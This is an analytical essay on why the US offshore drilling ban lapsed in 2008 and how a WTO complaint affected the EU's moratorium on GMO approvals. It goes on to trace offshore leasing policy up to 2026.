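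The oil industry also campaigned against the ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that fought to keep it, alleges in *End of an Era* that oil companies spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" on lobbying and publicity. It gives no breakdown, and the figure may well include spending on other subjects. Some of the effort went into polling. Fabrizio and Frederick (2008) presented the results of one poll, *National Opinion Survey*, to the Institute for Energy Research, a group that favours more drilling. Interviewers told supporters of Pelosi's plan, which would have kept rigs 50 miles from shore, that most of the oil that companies could reach soonest lay within that distance. The institute said in a release that the plan then lost considerable support.

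Lobbying alone probably did not end the ban in 2008, because the industry had wanted it gone for years. Lobbying may have helped direct public anger about petrol prices at the ban and away from other targets. In CNN's July poll, 68 percent of respondents named American oil companies as a major cause of high petrol prices, while 51 percent named federal limits on drilling.

### The last two weeks of September

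The House passed Pelosi's bill on 16 September. *House Democrats plan moratoriums in continuing resolution* (Snow, 2008) sets out its terms. The bill banned leasing within 50 miles of the shore. Between 50 and 100 miles, a state could ask for leasing off its coast, but neighbouring states could veto the request, and the state would get no share of the revenue. Denying states a share removed the main reason they might have had for asking. John Boehner, the House Republican leader, said the bill would permanently lock up almost 90 percent of the best offshore resources.

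Despite those restrictions, the bill was a large concession. Leaders who had refused any vote on drilling in July had now passed a bill that would open the outer part of the closed area to drilling. The Senate was unlikely to pass it, and Bush would probably have vetoed it.

The yearly ban was due to lapse on 30 September, and no Interior spending bill was ready to renew it. Republicans said Democratic leaders had held back the year's spending bills to block amendments against the ban, and Senator Thad Cochran of Mississippi repeated the charge in the Senate later that month. If the charge was true, the leaders expected to lose an open vote. They could now renew the ban only through a continuing resolution, a stopgap budget for the whole government.

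By 22 September the draft of that resolution included the ban. Jack Kingston, a Georgia Republican, wrote to Bush urging a veto, and 150 other House Republicans signed the letter. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each house, so these 151 members were more than the 146 needed to prevent an override if everyone voted. Bush could therefore block a stopgap budget containing the ban, and without a budget much of the government would close on 1 October, five weeks before the election.

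Democrats removed the ban the next day. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Democrats remove OCS leasing bans from continuing resolution* (2008) quotes a spokesman for Pelosi as saying the White House had made clear that any new drilling provision was "a nonstarter". David Obey, the party's chief budget negotiator, had settled the matter "so we can address the larger Bush financial crisis". The investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed eight days earlier, and the administration was asking Congress for money to rescue the banks.

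The Senate passed the resolution by 78 votes to 12, and the ban lapsed at the end of the month. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* (2008), hardly anyone noticed. It says the bank rescue might be the reason, but more likely both sides expected the fight to continue.

### Whether drilling would have lowered prices

Ending the ban would do almost nothing for petrol prices, according to the official estimate in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook 2007 with Projections to 2030* (2007), published early that year. If the restrictions ended in 2012, companies would start producing in the newly opened areas no earlier than 2017. By 2030, offshore output outside Alaska would be 2.4 million barrels a day, compared with 2.2 million if the restrictions continued. The effect on the price of oil would be "insignificant", because world supply and demand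 set that price.

Humphries dates the extra 200,000 barrels a day to 2020. The agency forecast them for 2030 and expected wider access to have no significant effect on production or prices before then. The best official forecast was therefore less encouraging for drivers than Congress's researchers reported. The agency also expected world production of about 117 million barrels a day by 2030, so the extra American oil would be less than 0.2% of the total.

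Supporters of drilling could fairly criticize the estimate's price assumptions. The agency assumed that oil would fall below $50 a barrel by 2014, in 2005 dollars, and cost only $59 in 2030. In the summer of 2008 oil cost more than twice that. Companies can profitably develop smaller fields at higher prices, and the agency itself noted that much of the newly opened oil would not be worth producing at the prices it had assumed. On the other hand, the agency also assumed that the eastern Gulf would open, although the 2006 law kept nearly all of it closed. Even five times the estimated output would have been under one percent of world output, and none of it would have arrived for years.

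The steepest part of the drop in oil prices, from $104 in September to $57 in November, came as the financial crisis spread and demand for fuel shrank. Traders could in theory have lowered prices at once because they expected more supply later, and crude did begin to fall soon after Bush's order of 14 July. But a small amount of oil a decade away is a weak reason for prices to halve in four months.

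In a CNN poll in July, however, 51 percent thought that more offshore drilling would lower petrol prices within a year. In the survey for the Institute for Energy Research, 70 percent thought that ending the ban would lower prices or hold them steady. Voters had rarely heard the official forecast on television. Oil Change International's *Official EIA Drilling Data Buried by Media* describes a Center for Economic and Policy Research study of 267 news programmes from mid-June to early August, only one of which cited the forecast. Oil Change International campaigns against the industry, but the count is simple enough to be credible.

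The petrol price could thus put pressure on the ban even though the ban had little effect on the price. Drilling was also one of the few responses Congress could offer that cost voters nothing and needed no new technology. Supporters of drilling had other arguments, chiefly that domestic oil would reduce dependence on foreign producers, but these had been available for decades and had not been enough to end the ban.

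### Why earlier price rises had not ended the ban

Oil had become suddenly expensive several times while the ban was in force.

| Date | Crude, per barrel | Regular petrol, per gallon | Majority in Congress | What happened to the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1990 | $36.04 | $1.16 (average for 1990) | Democratic | Congress renewed it and added new areas |
| July 2006 | $74.41 | $3.00 | Republican | Congress renewed it, then opened part of the Gulf in December |
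| December 2007 | $91.69 | $3.02 | Democratic | Congress renewed it |
| September 2008 | $104.11 | $3.70 | Democratic | It lapsed |

In 1990 crude more than doubled between June and October, a faster rise than in 2008. But the spike had an obvious cause, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August, and was over by February. The *Exxon Valdez* spill had also happened only a year and a half earlier.

The rise of 2005–06 is the better comparison, because it lasted longer and hurt about as many people. In September 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, 72 percent of Americans told a USA Today/Gallup poll that petrol prices were causing them hardship, compared with 71 percent in May 2008. But the share who thought the increase was more or less permanent rose from 62 percent in 2005 to 78 percent in 2008.

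The ban's defenders had not changed their case over those years. A Congressional Research Service report from January 2008 summarizes it as concern about environmental damage and coastal tourism. These concerns mattered to coastal members of both parties. Republicans controlled both the House and the Senate in 2006, so they could not blame Democrats for the ban without explaining why their own majority kept renewing it. The price rise of those years did weaken the restrictions somewhat, since Republicans got part of what they wanted in a House committee's 2005 plan to let states opt out and then in the Gulf law of December 2006. But petrol fell from $3.00 in July 2006 to $2.27 in October, just before that year's elections, which helped the ban's defenders.

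A stopgap budget was not enough to end the ban either. Congress also failed to pass its spending bills on time in 2006, and the ban survived.

The renewal of December 2007 is the strongest evidence that price alone did not end the ban. Crude was already close to $92 a barrel, and Bush, who had accepted the ban in every budget since taking office, signed it again. Nine months later he was threatening to veto the same clause. Crude cost 14 percent more by then and petrol 22 percent more, increases too small to explain the change. But in those months petrol had passed $4 a gallon for the first time, public opinion had shifted, and both parties had nominated candidates for president. Republicans could also blame a Democratic Congress, which they could not do in 2006.

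### Price against the other causes

Fuel prices can still explain the end of the ban, even though crude had lost 22 percent of its June value by the time the ban lapsed. Drivers saw a smaller fall, since petrol in September was only 10 percent below its July peak and a third more expensive than a year before. McCain, Bush and Pelosi had also taken their new positions between June and August, when prices were at or near their highest, and were unlikely to reverse them so close to an election.

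Opponents of the ban credited public pressure for ending it. Domenici said the American people had become outraged as petrol prices rose, and added, in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Domenici Statement on Passage of the Continuing Resolution* (2008), that Democratic leaders had "finally realized that the people have had enough". Pelosi's spokesman mentioned the veto threat and the financial crisis, but not petrol. Both explanations suited the side that gave them. NRDC had less to gain from crediting public pressure, but it too said that voters fed up with $4 petrol wanted "any action!". It also blamed the industry, the election year and the risk of a shutdown.

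The House bill of 16 September helps to separate these causes. By then Democratic leaders had conceded that the whole ban could not survive, and Pelosi had begun to give ground in August, a month before Lehman failed. Petrol prices and the coming election can explain that part of the retreat, but the financial crisis came too late to do so. The bill would still have kept the first 50 miles closed permanently, yet a week later its sponsors accepted a budget that left only the waters covered by the Gulf law protected. Opinion on drilling did not change in that week. They gave way because Bush could veto the budget, the deadline was 30 September, and the banking crisis had made a shutdown look much more dangerous.

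It is uncertain how much the banking crisis contributed to the end of the ban. Early in September it was unclear which side would give way over the budget. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was warning that a shutdown would stop payments to pensioners, and some Republican aides doubted that their senators would risk one. Without the crisis, Democrats might have dared Bush to veto a budget that kept the ban. But they might have backed down anyway, since polls showed public support for drilling and a shutdown could have threatened their election lead.

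Democratic leaders also gave up little in the short run by letting the ban lapse. The resolution funded the government only until 6 March 2009, by which time a new president and a new Congress would be in office. The government's existing leasing plan included only one sale in the reopened waters, off Virginia, no earlier than 2011. Pelosi's spokesman said the question would have to wait for the next president. Two days after the ban came out of the budget, Jeff Bingaman, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's energy committee, told reporters, "We'll revisit this issue next spring."

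## What the WTO complaint did to the European GMO moratorium

The European halt on GMO approvals mainly harmed farmers and seed companies in the Americas and imposed no noticeable cost on most Europeans. Americans angry about petrol prices could vote against politicians who kept the drilling ban, but these farmers and companies had no vote in Europe. They had to persuade their own governments to act, and in May 2003 three of those governments filed WTO complaints against the EU.

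### How a WTO dispute puts pressure on a government

A government that believes another is breaking trade rules must first ask it for confidential talks, called consultations. If these fail within 60 days, it can ask for a panel, usually three trade experts who hear both sides and write a report. The accused government can do little to obstruct the process, according to *A unique contribution*, the WTO's introduction for general readers. It can block the creation of the panel only once. The panel's report becomes a ruling unless every WTO member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Either side can appeal before then, but only on points of law.

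A government that loses a WTO dispute has to bring its policy into line with the ruling. It usually gets between 8 and 15 months, according to a WTO brochure. If it misses the deadline, it has to negotiate compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If those talks fail, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), the treaty behind this system, makes retaliation the last resort. The first aim is usually to get the offending measure withdrawn.

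Retaliation is meant to create opponents of the policy inside the country that keeps it. The country that wins the complaint should normally target goods from the same sector as the dispute, but it can target other sectors if that would not work. Exporters with no interest in GMOs could therefore lose sales and have a reason to lobby for a change. But the rules limit retaliation to roughly the value of the trade the winner has lost, and the loser pays nothing for the years before the deadline. A government willing to bear the cost can keep its policy, as the EU did with its ban on hormone-treated beef.

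Most disputes end long before that point. By July 2005 members had brought about 332 cases, and only about 130 had gone through the full panel process. According to the brochure, compliance with rulings is about 90 percent. A complaint can therefore change a government's behaviour before any ruling, which makes its effect hard to measure.

### Why the United States complained, and how narrowly

*Of Executive Preferences and Societal Constraints* (Young 2011) traces how pressure on the US government grew after American biotechnology companies began complaining to it about EU approvals in 1995. At first few businesses wanted a WTO case, because apart from the companies themselves only maize farmers were losing sales, and those farmers had never sold much to Europe. But American farmers kept adopting new varieties that the EU had not approved and that were hard to keep separate from the rest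 of the harvest, so one unapproved variety could keep a much larger quantity of maize out of the EU. Other countries also hesitated to grow or import such varieties because they feared losing their own sales to Europe.

By the end of 2002, leading members of Congress were writing to President Bush to demand a WTO complaint. In January 2003 Robert Zoellick, the US trade representative, called the moratorium "immoral". An EU spokeswoman replied that the EU would fight a case and expected to win, according to an Associated Press report in GMWatch's *EU attacks as "scandalous" US's African linkage of WTO case* (2003). Some American officials opposed raising tensions with Europe, and the administration waited to file until the conventional war in Iraq was over.

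The United States and Canada requested consultations on 13 May 2003, and Argentina followed a day later. The announcement from Zoellick's office, carried in Times Higher Education as *U.S. and Cooperating Countries File WTO Case Against EU Moratorium* (2003), also named Egypt, which never filed. It quoted Margot Wallström, the EU's own environment commissioner, who had called the moratorium "illegal and not justified" in July 2000.

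The Commission replied the same day, in a statement carried in Times Higher Education's *European Commission regrets US decision to file WTO case on GMOs* (2003). Pascal Lamy, the trade commissioner, denied there was a moratorium, saying the EU was processing applications. The Commission also pointed to two cottonseed oils that had recently gone on sale. But it explained the lack of new authorisations by saying that the EU's rules had been incomplete, which came close to admitting that the delay was deliberate.

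In their complaint, the three governments challenged the general halt, the failure to decide on 27 particular products, and the bans that six member states had imposed on products with EU approval. They did not challenge the EU's labelling laws or its right to require approval. American farm and biotechnology groups objected to the whole EU system, and most observers had expected the United States to attack all of it.

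Young interviewed officials on both sides and gives several reasons for this restraint. The Bush administration wanted to avoid setting a precedent that others could use against American regulators, limit the damage to relations with Europe, and be sure of winning. The choice also made the complaint much easier to satisfy. The EU would have needed a qualified majority of governments and an absolute majority in the European Parliament to change its approval laws, but the Commission could end the halt with powers it already had.

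### The claimed loss of $300 million a year

The usual figure for American losses, $300 million a year in maize exports, came from the farm lobby. The American Farm Bureau Federation claimed that maize exporters had lost about that much every year since October 1998, FreightWaves reported. Fred Yoder of the National Corn Growers Association told a Senate committee that the loss was "more than $300 million per year" (*Testimony of Fred Yoder*). But Lavery (2003) reported for a St. Louis radio station that Yoder put the cost at $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year.

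CropChoice repeated the figure from the Financial Times in October 2002, and GMWatch's *Stakes High in U.S./EC Genetically Modified Crops Dispute at WTO* attributes a version that includes soy to the State Department. The Congressional Research Service (2007) was more cautious, writing that the moratorium "reportedly" cost maize growers $300 million a year. A later edition, *Agricultural Biotechnology*, calls the figure an industry estimate.

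The $300 million estimate looks high. The American Corn Growers Association, a rival group that blamed exporters for pushing GMOs on unwilling customers, said in a release published by IATP that maize exports to Europe fell from 2 million tons in the 1997–98 season to 137,000 tons in 1998–99. Losing 1.9 million tons would cost $300 million only if maize sold for about $160 a ton. American farmers were getting about $2 a bushel in those years, or roughly $80 a ton, which would make the loss about $150 million. The same association estimated that growers had lost $814 million over five years, or $163 million a year, across Europe, Japan and other markets.

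The $300 million figure is possible, because export prices are higher than farm prices and a different base year would give a different result. But lost sales to Europe are not the same as lost income, because farmers could sell the maize elsewhere, though perhaps for less. David Byrne, the EU's health commissioner, argued that GMO products sold badly in Europe because consumers did not want them, which no ruling could change.

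Even if the WTO had accepted the estimate in full, American sanctions could not have gone far above $300 million a year, a small sum in transatlantic trade worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The United States had more at stake in other markets. In its first submission, it expressed concern that the European halt had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GMO products too (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007, *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case*, a paper for the UN's trade and development body).

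### Three and a half years of litigation

The EU used its one chance to block the panel on 18 August 2003, and WTO members set up the panel eleven days later. USTR's chronology shows how far the case then fell behind the WTO's target times.

| Stage | Target | This case |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days | 13 May to 7 August 2003: 86 days |
| Setting up the panel and choosing its members | 45 days | 7 August 2003 to 4 March 2004: 7 months |
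| Final report to the parties | 6 months | March 2004 to May 2006: 26 months |
| Report to all WTO members | 3 weeks | May to 29 September 2006: about 4 months |
| Adoption as a ruling | 60 days | 29 September to 21 November 2006: 53 days |
| Total | About 1 year | 3 years and 6 months |

Lieberman and Zito's *Contested frames* calls the case the longest dispute the WTO had ever handled. Much of the delay arose because the governments jointly asked for more time to write their arguments, and the panel added more by deciding to consult scientific experts. The complainants also waited until 23 February 2004 to ask the WTO's director-general to choose the panel's members, though they could have asked about three weeks after the WTO set the panel up. They may still have been arguing over names. By the time a panel was ready to hear the case, the EU's new labelling laws were almost in force.

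### What the panel found and what it left alone

The panel made three main findings under the SPS Agreement, the WTO agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health measures:

- The EU applied a general de facto moratorium on approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, and this led to undue delay.
- There was also undue delay in the procedures for 24 of the 27 products that the complainants had named.
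- All the national safeguard bans at issue broke the agreement, because the six governments had not based them on risk assessments that met its definition.

The panel judged whether a delay was undue more by the reason for it than by its length. The application for one modified potato had been pending for more than seven years, and the panel still held that the complainants had not proved the delay undue.

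The panel rejected two possible excuses for the general halt, for reasons Oliva and Zarrilli explain. The first was that the old rules were inadequate and the EU was writing better ones. The panel replied that requirements in a future law did not yet apply, and that if the EU thought labelling and traceability so important, it could have approved products on condition that companies provided them. The second excuse was that the science was still developing. A government could take the time it reasonably needed to check a product, but allowing unlimited caution would make the duty to decide meaningless.

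The complainants lost on several points. They had argued that the moratorium was a health measure and therefore needed a risk assessment under the agreement. According to InforMEA's summary, the panel decided that it was only a decision to put off other decisions, not a health measure. ASIL's note on the report suggests that the panel could reasonably have decided otherwise. It would then have had to examine whether the EU had scientific grounds for the halt, which is much harder than judging a delay.

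The panel did not decide whether GMOs are safe, or whether they differ in any relevant way from conventional products. It also did not rule on whether the EU may require approval before sale, because nobody had asked it to. The precautionary principle holds that governments may act against a risk before the science is conclusive, and the panel considered its legal status too unsettled to resolve in this case. The panel set aside the Cartagena Protocol, an environmental treaty on GMOs that the EU had invoked, because none of the three complainants had joined it.

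Both sides could claim success, and neither appealed. USTR's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2006) reported that the panel had upheld the main US claims. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium* reported that the Commission called the ruling obsolete because the EU had decided on ten GMO applications since the complaint.

### The new laws and the first approval

By then the EU had replaced the rules under which approvals had stopped. In October 2002, Directive 2001/18 replaced the 1990 directive on the release of GMOs into the environment. Two more laws followed in September 2003. Regulation 1829/2003 gave the assessment of GMO food and feed to a central body, the European Food Safety Authority. It also required labels on all food that contained GMOs or came from them, including biscuits baked with oil from modified maize. Regulation 1830/2003, on traceability, required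 every business in the supply chain to record which products contained or came from GMOs and pass that information on to its customers.

Both regulations applied from 18 April 2004. On 19 May, the Commission approved sweetcorn from Bt11, an insect-resistant maize owned by the Swiss company Syngenta. Syngenta's predecessor Novartis had applied for approval in the Netherlands in February 1999. Dutch assessors and the EU's scientific committee had both found the sweetcorn as safe as ordinary sweetcorn.

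The member states had still not agreed to it. Their committee gave no opinion, so on 4 February 2004 the Commission sent its proposal to the Council, which had three months to act. Times Higher Education's *Commission authorises import of canned GM-sweet corn under new strict labelling conditions* (2004), a copy of the Commission's announcement, lists how each government voted on 26 April. Adding up their weighted votes gives the following:

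| Position | Governments | Votes out of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| For | Finland, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom | 35 |
| Against | Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal | 29 |
| Abstained | Belgium, Germany, Spain | 23 |

Approval needed 62 votes. The Council deadlocked, so the decision passed to the Commission, which authorised Bt 11 sweetcorn by consensus (Agence Europe, *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn*, 2004).

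The approval was worth little to American maize growers. Importers had been free to bring in Bt11 grain since 1998, and food companies already used it in oil, syrup and snacks. The decision added only canned and fresh sweetcorn and did not allow anyone to plant the crop in Europe. It mattered because the Commission had finally taken the last step in the procedure over the objections of several governments.

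### The case for trade pressure

The Commission could have overruled the deadlocked governments years earlier, but it approved no GMO until a WTO case was under way. Yoder told the Senate committee that the maize growers no longer trusted EU officials to act "without outside pressure", and the record up to 2003 supported their view.

The dates are also consistent with the complaint having influenced the approval. The European Communities, as the EU was known at the WTO, dated their first written defence 17 May 2004. The Commission approved the sweetcorn two days later, and the panel held its first hearing on 2 June. The approval helped the EU's lawyers, who later argued that the halt was over and that the panel should not rule on it.

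The vote of 26 April is further evidence that trade pressure helped end the moratorium. The rules that the five governments had demanded in June 1999 were now in force, yet four of the five still voted against the product. The new laws evidently had not won these governments over, so somebody had to overrule them. According to FoodNavigator's *EU ruling paves the way for GM sales* (2004), a trade news report from the day of the approval, the threat of WTO sanctions had left Brussels "little choice".

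That goes too far, because sanctions were still a long way off. The panel was not fully formed until March 2004. Even if it had met every target date, it would have ruled in about November, and the EU would then have had the usual time to comply, so it would have faced no retaliation before the summer of 2005. The EU had also shown in the dispute over hormone-treated beef that it could tolerate sanctions. The American government was more cautious than the trade press. In September 2006 it described the approvals as coming "after, and perhaps in response to," its complaint, but denied that they had ended the moratorium.

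### The case for the new laws

The best evidence for the other explanation predates the complaint. Young reports, from interviews with an American and a Commission official in Washington in January 2001, that the Commission had already promised the United States it would resume approvals once the new rules were in place. The interviews took place more than two years before the WTO case and just before Bush became president. In 2004, with the new rules in place, the Commission resumed approvals as promised.

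The Commission's reply to the complaint on 13 May 2003 also suggests that it already planned to resume approvals. Byrne called the completion of the new rules "imminent", and the Commission expected that it might grant some applications within months. It can hardly have made these plans because of a complaint it was answering that day. Its timing in 2004 is also consistent with a plan tied to the new rules. By sending the Bt11 proposal to the Council on 4 February, it ensured that the three-month deadline would run out just after the labelling laws took effect.

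The laws also changed some votes. Of the eight governments still insisting on them in October 2001, four (Finland, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden) voted for the sweetcorn in April 2004. Canned sweetcorn was easy to accept because nobody would grow it in Europe, and the four governments may have had other reasons. But their votes suggest that some governments had been sincere in demanding new laws.

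The panel did not accept the pending laws as an excuse, but that does not weaken this explanation. The panel was judging whether the EU had a right to wait for those laws, and governments could have been waiting for them even without that right.

The Commission preferred this account, and had good reason to, because admitting that the complaint had worked would have encouraged more complaints. When the panel's draft report leaked in February 2006, a spokesman called it "largely of historical interest", and Agence Europe's *Previous European Moratorium on GMOs deemed to have been against multilateral trade* (2006) relays the official view that approvals had resumed because the stronger rules had come into effect. The undertaking of 2001 is better evidence, because nobody had a WTO case to defend at the time. But it was a promise to the United States, so American pressure may have helped to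 produce it, and it set no date.

### Whether the complaint sped up both

The two explanations are compatible. The complaint could have hurried the new laws through, and then hurried the Commission into using them.

There is little evidence for the first effect. On 18 August 2003, three months after the complaint, Byrne said the EU had updated its rules "only a month ago" (Times Higher Education, *European Commission regrets the request for a WTO panel on GMOs*, 2003). But the drafts were already before the European Parliament when the United States filed, so the complaint can have brought the new rules forward by a few months at most. American threats in 2002 may have helped, though Wallström thought outside pressure could only make a difficult debate harder.

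The second effect is more plausible. Once the laws were in force, the Commission had to either overrule several governments or wait for them to agree. With a case under way, each further month of inaction would have been more evidence of undue delay, and the Commission could no longer say that its rules were incomplete. The complaint also gave commissioners who wanted approvals an argument against colleagues who did not.

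The new laws therefore probably explain why approvals resumed in the spring of 2004, and the complaint helps explain why the Commission did not allow another delay. Without the complaint, approvals would most likely have resumed anyway, perhaps a year or two later. Petrol prices played a larger role in the United States, where no reform was already under way that would have ended the drilling ban in 2008.

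### What the ruling added

The 2006 ruling came too late to end the halt, but it may have speeded up approvals. Young counts two GMO varieties approved for food or feed in 2004, one in 2005, one in 2006 and then six in 2007. (The Commission's totals are higher. The difference probably comes from counting decisions, because a variety such as the maize NK603 needed one approval as feed and another as food.)

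The ruling did not persuade the member states. Between 2004 and 2009 their committee voted 23 times on GMO food and feed, and every proposal fell well short of a qualified majority. The change took place inside the Commission, where the trade department pressed the health department to process applications faster, especially for varieties that mattered to the complainants. European livestock farmers and feed makers also began lobbying for approvals in 2007, because they were struggling to find enough feed free of unapproved varieties. Their lobbying surely accounted for some of that year's increase.

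*When Cooperation Fails* (2009), by Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer, is the main book on the dispute and concludes that the many attempts to settle it failed. But it credits international law with steering the conflict into legal channels and so preventing a trade war, according to *Who Decides and Why?* (2010), a review on the blog Opinio Juris. In *An Initial Response* (2010), their reply to reviewers on the same blog, Pollack and Shaffer argue that the Commission concentrated on approving the few products that American and Canadian farmers cared about, for sale but not for planting. They argue that this satisfied the complainants and so reduced the pressure on the EU to weaken its rules.

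The EU had until 11 January 2008, after one extension, to comply with the WTO ruling. Six days later the United States asked for permission to impose sanctions. The EU objected, which sent the request to arbitration. In February the two sides agreed to suspend the arbitration while they kept talking. By March 2010 the United States had still not published a list of goods to target. American farmers were pressing less hard because China was buying more of their soybeans. With EU approvals under way, it would also have been harder to convince the WTO that the EU was not complying.

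## What reopened after each moratorium and what stayed closed

By late 2026 the US government had sold no oil leases in the Atlantic or Pacific waters that reopened in October 2008. The EU had approved dozens of GMO products for import since 2004 but only one new crop for planting, and the company that owned it gave up on it after two seasons. In both cases, other obstacles remained after the moratorium ended.

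### What a lease sale requires

When the spending clause lapsed, the Interior Department still could not auction the reopened seabed, because the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act allows sales only in areas listed in the current five-year programme. Preparing a new programme requires a request for information, three successive proposals and a final approval. The interior secretary can drop an area at any stage, but adding one usually means returning to an earlier stage. Each sale then normally needs an environmental review. A company that wins a lease needs approval for its drilling plans, and the neighbouring state can object that they conflict with its coastal rules.

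Until 2008, supporters of the ban had to win in Congress every year. Afterwards, supporters of drilling had to get an area through all of these steps, and a new president could send them back to the first one. Three presidents have tried:

| Plan | Atlantic | Pacific | Eastern Gulf | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 (Bush) | Sales in three areas | Sales in two areas off California | Part | Obama replaced it |
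| March 2010 (Obama) | Middle and southern Atlantic | None | Beyond 125 miles from Florida, if Congress agreed | Dropped after the Deepwater Horizon spill |
| January 2015 (Obama) | One sale, in 2021 | None | Only the part already open | Obama dropped the Atlantic sale in March 2016 |
| January 2018 (Trump) | Nine sales | Seven sales | Included | Never completed |
| November 2025 (Trump) | None | Six sales off California | Two sales | Still a draft |

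### Deepwater Horizon

The Bush administration published its draft on 16 January 2009, four days before leaving office. Ken Salazar, President Obama's interior secretary, gave the public six more months to comment and then prepared a smaller plan, which Obama announced on 31 March 2010. The plan left out the Pacific but kept a lease sale off Virginia, which would have been the first in the Atlantic since the early 1980s.

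On 20 April the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded off Louisiana, killing eleven workers. The well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. Obama cancelled the Virginia sale in May and suspended deepwater drilling for several months. On 1 December Salazar announced that the next programme, for 2012 to 2017, would contain no sales in the Atlantic or in the part of the eastern Gulf that the March plan would have opened.

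The Virginia sale might have failed even without the spill. The Defense Department had concluded that drilling would interfere with military training in about three quarters of the area. Virginia's governor wanted the sale, but federal law gave the state no share of the revenue. The spill was still clearly the immediate cause, since the administration had backed the sale in March despite these problems and cancelled it within weeks of the accident.

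Public support for offshore drilling recovered faster than the leasing plans did. In Pew's polling, support for more drilling fell to 44 percent after the spill but was back at 65 percent by March 2012. By then the department had nearly finished a five-year programme that excluded the Atlantic until 2017. Officials had been choosing the areas for that programme when support temporarily fell.

The accident did less lasting damage to the industry in the Gulf, where it happened, than in the Atlantic. The government resumed lease sales in the Gulf in December 2011, and by 2019 the Gulf was producing more oil than ever. Companies had platforms, pipelines and workers there, and the nearby states supported them. They had no platforms, pipelines or workers in the Atlantic, where most coastal communities that took a position opposed them.

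### Withdrawals by three presidents

Obama tried once more to open part of the Atlantic, planning a single lease sale for 2021. His administration dropped it in March 2016, citing opposition from coastal communities, conflicts with military activities and weak market conditions. Oil had fallen below $40 a barrel. In December 2016 Obama withdrew most of the American Arctic and some undersea canyons in the Atlantic from leasing, with no end date.

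President Trump revoked that withdrawal in April 2017. Bush had lifted a withdrawal in 2008 without a legal challenge, but this time environmental groups sued. In March 2019 a federal judge in Alaska ruled that the Lands Act lets a president close waters but not reopen those an earlier president closed. President Biden had restored Obama's withdrawal by 2021, so an appeals court set the ruling aside that year without deciding the question. If the judge was right, only Congress can end an indefinite withdrawal, which makes it much stronger than the one Bush cancelled.

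Trump's draft programme of January 2018 proposed 47 sales in 25 of the 26 planning areas. Within a week, his interior secretary, Ryan Zinke, promised Florida's Republican governor, Rick Scott, that the state was "off the table". The Interior Department shelved the whole draft in 2019, after the ruling in Alaska.

Trump favoured drilling, but in September 2020, two months before a presidential election, he ordered the closure of the eastern Gulf and the Atlantic coast off Florida, Georgia and South Carolina. A second order added North Carolina. Both orders took effect on 1 July 2022 and run until 30 June 2032. The closure in the 2006 Gulf law, which had remained in force through the high petrol prices of 2008, expired the day before the orders took effect, so the eastern Gulf stayed closed.

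Biden went further in January 2025, two weeks before leaving office, by withdrawing more than 625 million acres with no end date. The area included the whole Atlantic coast, the eastern Gulf and the Pacific off California, Oregon and Washington. Trump revoked this withdrawal on his first day back in office but left his own 2020 withdrawals in place.

### The programme proposed in 2025

Biden's leasing programme for 2024 to 2029 contained three sales, all in the Gulf. On 20 November 2025 the Trump administration ordered officials to replace it by October 2026, according to the Department of the Interior's *Interior Launches Expansive 11th National Offshore Leasing Program* (2025). The first proposal has 34 sales. Of these, 21 are off Alaska, seven in the Gulf and six in the Pacific, according to *11th National OCS Oil and Gas Leasing Program*, an overview by the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management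 (BOEM), the agency that ran offshore leasing.

According to BOEM's *11th National Oil and Gas Leasing Program Development*, none of the proposed lease sales is in the Atlantic or off Washington and Oregon. Trump's 2020 withdrawals explain the lack of sales from North Carolina to Florida. The coast from Virginia to Maine has been legally available since January 2025, but the administration left it out even though it wanted as much drilling as possible.

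The six Pacific sales are all off California, where the government has issued no new federal leases since the mid-1980s, according to the campaign group Oceana's *Interior Department Proposes Plan to Wreck America’s Coasts with Offshore Drilling*. The first two, off central and southern California, are due in 2027, and BOEM's *Project Overview* describes an environmental study to support them. The public had until 30 March 2026 to comment on what the study should cover.

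OEDigital's *Trump Proposal Opens California Coast to Drilling, Drawing Fierce Opposition* reports that the draft schedules the two eastern Gulf sales for 2029 and 2030 but acknowledges that the area is withdrawn until 2032. Trump or his successor would have to lift the 2020 order first. Florida's Republicans have objected, as they did in 2020, according to the trade magazine WorkBoat. Rick Scott, now a senator, told the shipping publication Riviera that the state's coasts "must remain off the table for oil drilling".

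The programme was still unfinished in late 2026. According to the law firm Liskow, the November draft was the second of five steps, and Biden's programme stays in force until June 2029 unless a new one replaces it. On 10 August 2026 California officials were still preparing for the next proposal, according to Monterey County NOW's *Panetta, local officials prepare for next round of offshore oil and gas*. The Lands Act gives the public 90 days to comment on that proposal and Congress at least 60 days to review the final version. Even if the department had published the next proposal the following day, it could not have approved a final programme before January 2027.

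The administration is also putting pressure on California. In September 2026 it began a federal review of the state's coastal management programme, under which a state commission has shaped development along the shore for decades. Environmental groups fear the review could weaken the state's control, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump administration ratchets up its fight to get more oil flowing* (2026). Since 2018, California law has barred state agencies from approving new pipelines or other infrastructure in state waters to serve new federal leases, so a company that bought such a lease would need another way to bring the oil ashore.

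### The 2026 war with Iran

The US and Israeli war with Iran in 2026 disrupted oil supplies and raised prices to their highest in four years. A price shock in 2008 had ended a 27-year-old offshore drilling ban, but leasing policy hardly changed in 2026, mainly because the government already favoured leasing and had no annually renewed ban left to drop.

Before the war, a tax and spending law of July 2025 had ordered 30 lease sales in the Gulf, and the draft programme had come out that November. After the war began, the department kept to the sales that the law required. The August 2026 sale offered about 81 million acres, close to the 80.4 million the department had proposed in February. According to MarineLink, that proposal left out the waters that Trump had withdrawn in 2020. The war did not lead Trump to lift that withdrawal or speed up the California sales enough to hold one in 2026.

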